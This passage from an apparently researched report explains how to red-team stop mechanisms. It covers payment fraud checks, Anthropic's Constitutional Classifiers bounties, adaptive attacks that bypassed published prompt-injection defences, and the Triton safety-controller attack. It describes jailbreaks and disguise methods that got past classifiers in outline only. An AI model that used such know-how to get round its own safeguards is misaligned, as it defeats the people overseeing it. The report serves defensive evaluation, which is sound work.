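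*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) also recommends attacking the complete defence where possible. It adds that a complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and that targeting those can make an attack simpler and stronger. In an invoice pipeline, the weak point may be the software that reads the bank account number from a scan, or the clerk who clears the queue on Friday afternoon.

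### Checking the right answers

An attacked test case counts only if the attack leaves the right answer unchanged. If a tester changes a valid invoice from 100 chairs to 110 to trigger a stop, the stop is correct. *JevAdvBench* screened its edits for this reason.

Testers can also win by satisfying the grader without causing the harm. Sharma and colleagues found this in many of their most serious reports. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored points because of their length.

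Automated graders also make mistakes. In a later public test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That share is large compared with the failure rates such tests are meant to measure. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A company should do the same, and also check a sample of the attacks that seemed to fail.

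When the team tries several attacks on each case, it should report the number of cases in which at least one attack succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this because an attacker will use whichever attack works on each case. For Jev, counting this way roughly doubled the attackers' measured success rate in *JevAdvBench*.

### Repeating the test after changes

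If the company changes the defence after a test, the old attack is no longer adaptive, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out, so the red team has to look for a new attack. A new model version, a different threshold, an edited prompt and a retrained check all count as changes.

Rerunning the old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can reveal that an update has reopened a weakness. But a pass shows only that those attacks now fail. If engineers repaired the pipeline by training it on the same attacks, they should expect it to pass even if the underlying weakness remains.

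A company that buys its model from a provider may not learn of every update. If the provider reveals the model version, the company can record it with each test. Otherwise, it can schedule a fresh search at regular intervals.

### Five figures to report together

A test should measure missed stops under attack, forced stops under attack, false stops on clean traffic, time to halt, and harm done before the halt. Time to halt runs from the first evidence that should have triggered the stop until the action actually ends, including the time people take to decide.

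Suppose 10,000 invoices arrive in a week. 9,900 are ordinary sound invoices, 50 are frauds designed to pass the checks, and 50 are sound invoices that a rival is trying to get stopped. A fraudulent payment costs $500, a review costs $10, and the clerks decide every escalated case correctly. The table compares four mechanisms. The last one uses the same check as the third but runs it a day after payment, when stopping a payment saves only 25% of the money.

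| Mechanism | Missed stops under attack | Forced stops under attack | False stops, clean traffic | Time to halt | Lost before the halt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | None | $0 | $100,000 |
| Stops nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – | $25,000 |
| Check before payment | 10% | 40% | 2% | None | $0 | $5,130 |
| Same check, after payment | 10% | 40% | 2% | One day | $16,875 | $22,005 |

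The total cost consists of reviews, missed frauds, and money lost before a halt. For the check before payment, that is 263 reviews at $10 each and five missed frauds at $500 each.

The mechanism that stops everything would look perfect if the company reported only missed stops, even though it costs four times as much as having no mechanism, and so would the mechanism that stops nothing if the company reported only false and forced stops. The last two mechanisms have the same stop rates, but the one that stops late costs more than four times as much as the other.

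The total can't replace the other figures, because it depends on how much of the traffic is hostile, and attackers can change that.

### What zero failures prove

If a mechanism never fails in *n* independent red-team trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Auditors can use the same calculation when they find no errors in a sample of invoices.

With 300 trials and no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

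The trials are often less independent than they look. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 test cases, a reasonable number for showing that defences fail, but these combined 52 attacks with only 16 user scenarios. If a defence had passed all 100, the formula would give a bound of 3%. If cases that share an attack always succeed or fail together, there are only 52 independent trials and the bound is 5.6%. If cases that share a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 16 and the bound is about 17%.

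Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials, not to cases an attacker finds by searching for failures. Suppose one invoice layout in 10,000 gets past every check. A test of 300 random layouts has about a 3% chance of finding one that does. An attacker who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the layout. This can happen even though the failure rate on random layouts is well within the bound.

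The time the search took is therefore also worth reporting. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) says that every leading model the institute tested could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours of skilled work may be too much for one fraudulent payment of $500, but it is very little if the same method works on 100 such payments.

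### Defences that passed fixed tests

Four evaluations between 2017 and 2025 retested published defences with attacks designed for each one.

| Evaluation | Defences | Earlier tests by the designers | Result of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors of altered images, from seven papers | Almost none with adaptive attacks | All evaded |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from leading conferences | Nearly all with adaptive attacks | All circumvented, at least in part |
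| Zhan and colleagues | 8 defences for software agents | No adaptive attacks | All bypassed, in more than 50% of cases |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defences for language models | Fixed attacks or weak automated searches | Most bypassed in more than 90% of cases |

The 2020 result is the most troubling of the four, because nearly all of those designers had tried to test against adaptive attackers. Tramèr and colleagues found that many had reused an attack built for an older defence. The attacks Tramèr and colleagues developed were consistently simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. The designers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

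Zhan and colleagues tested two agents built from small open models and gave the attacker access to the internals of both the agents and the defences. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. The adapted attacks succeeded more often against the defended agents than ordinary attacks did against the undefended ones. The undefended agents faced an easier attack, so this comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agents weaker.

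Nasr and colleagues combined three kinds of automated search with a public contest that drew more than 500 people. One defence that had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the new ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that relies only on automated testing will therefore overestimate its security, at least with the tools of 2025.

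At least two of the 43 defences are counted twice because they appear in both 2025 evaluations. The sample is also not random, since the researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and Carlini took part in three of the four evaluations. Still, none of the defences held up as its designers had claimed.

Almost all of these checks depend on how a learned model behaves when it reads the attacker's input. The record is therefore strong evidence against trusting such a check just because it passed a fixed test. It is weaker evidence about a rule that compares the bank account with a list the attacker can't edit. To learn how well that rule resists attack, testers would have to attack the list and the people who maintain it.

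### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a hard stop that people have tested for an unusually long time. One classifier checks each request and can veto it before the model answers. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and aborts it if the score crosses a threshold. The classifiers are named after the constitution, a set of written rules that Anthropic used to generate the training examples.

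For the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. No participant obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

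However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the participants had not attacked this version, so the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

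In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a guarded model, trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

This shows that the 3/*n* bound means little against people who learn. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 had taken place by the end of the fifth day without a complete success. Treating them as independent trials would have given an upper bound of about 0.0014% on the success rate per chat, but within the next two days, four people had succeeded.

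*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check that needs very little compute monitors the model's internal signals on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which examines both the request and the answer. The table compares this design with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

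| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Successor | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

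The successor's red team spent about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The refusal rate was measured over a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic reports that the successor requires roughly 1% more computation and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's, using the older figure of 0.38%. The drop is about 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the first design in the table.

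The successor clearly saves computing, but its gain in security is less certain. Even if it were as vulnerable per attempt as the first design, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in so few attempts. The tests also differed in the bounty's payment rules and the protected models. The successful attacker took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability, which could then be reused, so the rate per attempt is a poor guide to whether the next attempt would succeed.

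A missed stop may do less harm than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues measured two methods that disguise requests and answers to get past the classifiers. The model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other, so an attacker who used them would get worse help. Other methods may reduce the model's performance less.

Results also depend on who does the testing. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) then reported that a fully automated search succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. None of the bounties paid anyone to make the classifiers refuse other people's harmless requests, so these exercises did not measure forced stops.

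### Testing the stop itself

All these tests concern the decision to stop, but the stop itself can also fail, and nobody may notice for years if no stop is needed. Operators of industrial trip systems therefore run periodic proof tests. They simulate a dangerous condition, such as excessive pressure, and check that the signal passes through the controller and that the valve closes.

If hidden faults appear at a rate of *λ* per year and the plant tests every *T* years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The share of time in which the trip wouldn't work is then about

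*λT*/2.

With one hidden fault every 50 years, *λ* is 0.02. Yearly tests keep the share at about 1%, while a test every five years allows about 5%. An incomplete test is much less effective. If the yearly test misses one fault in ten, such as a valve that closes but leaks, and only an overhaul after 15 years would reveal it, the share rises to about 2.4%. Most of that comes from the faults the test can't find.

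A company can run a similar drill on a payment pipeline. It sends a small payment to an account it owns at another bank, then asks its own bank to stop the payment. The drill shows whether the bank accepts the request, who has to approve it and how long each step takes, whereas sending the request to a test server would show only that the software can write the message. Repeating the drill in the evening or during a holiday gives a better idea of the worst delay. If the pipeline pays 30 invoices a minute and halting it takes four minutes, it will pay another 120 after someone has decided to stop it.

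A drill that shuts down a plant stops production, so operators often run the full test during planned maintenance and move valves only part of the way between full tests. Technicians may bypass part of the trip while they work on it, and if they forget to remove the bypass, the protection stays disabled, so the drill should end with a check that the stop is active again.

The formula assumes that faults appear at random, but an attacker can disable the stop an hour before it is needed, even if it passed last month's test.

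### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, were designed to shut down the process if it became dangerous. The attackers got into a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and from there they used malicious software now known as Triton to try to load their own code. The controllers have a key switch that can prevent reprogramming, but someone had left the switch set to allow it.

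In August some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down safely. An investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. In December the security firm FireEye described the attack and said it thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

With the same access, an attacker could have rewritten the safety controllers to trip needlessly or to not trip at all. In this case the controllers failed closed, so the plant lost production but the attackers were exposed.

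An ordinary proof test might not have revealed altered code in the controller. It checks whether high pressure closes the valve, and altered code could pass the test and later ignore a real emergency. To find such code, engineers have to compare the controller's program with an approved copy, using equipment that the attacker can't reach through the same workstation.

For a payment pipeline, the red team should log in as an ordinary clerk and try to raise a threshold, switch off a check or change the bank's contact for stop requests. It should also send the bank a forged request to halt a payment, and block a genuine one to see whether anyone notices. The company can then compare the live settings with a copy that the clerk's login can't edit. This comparison interrupts nothing, so the company can run it every day.
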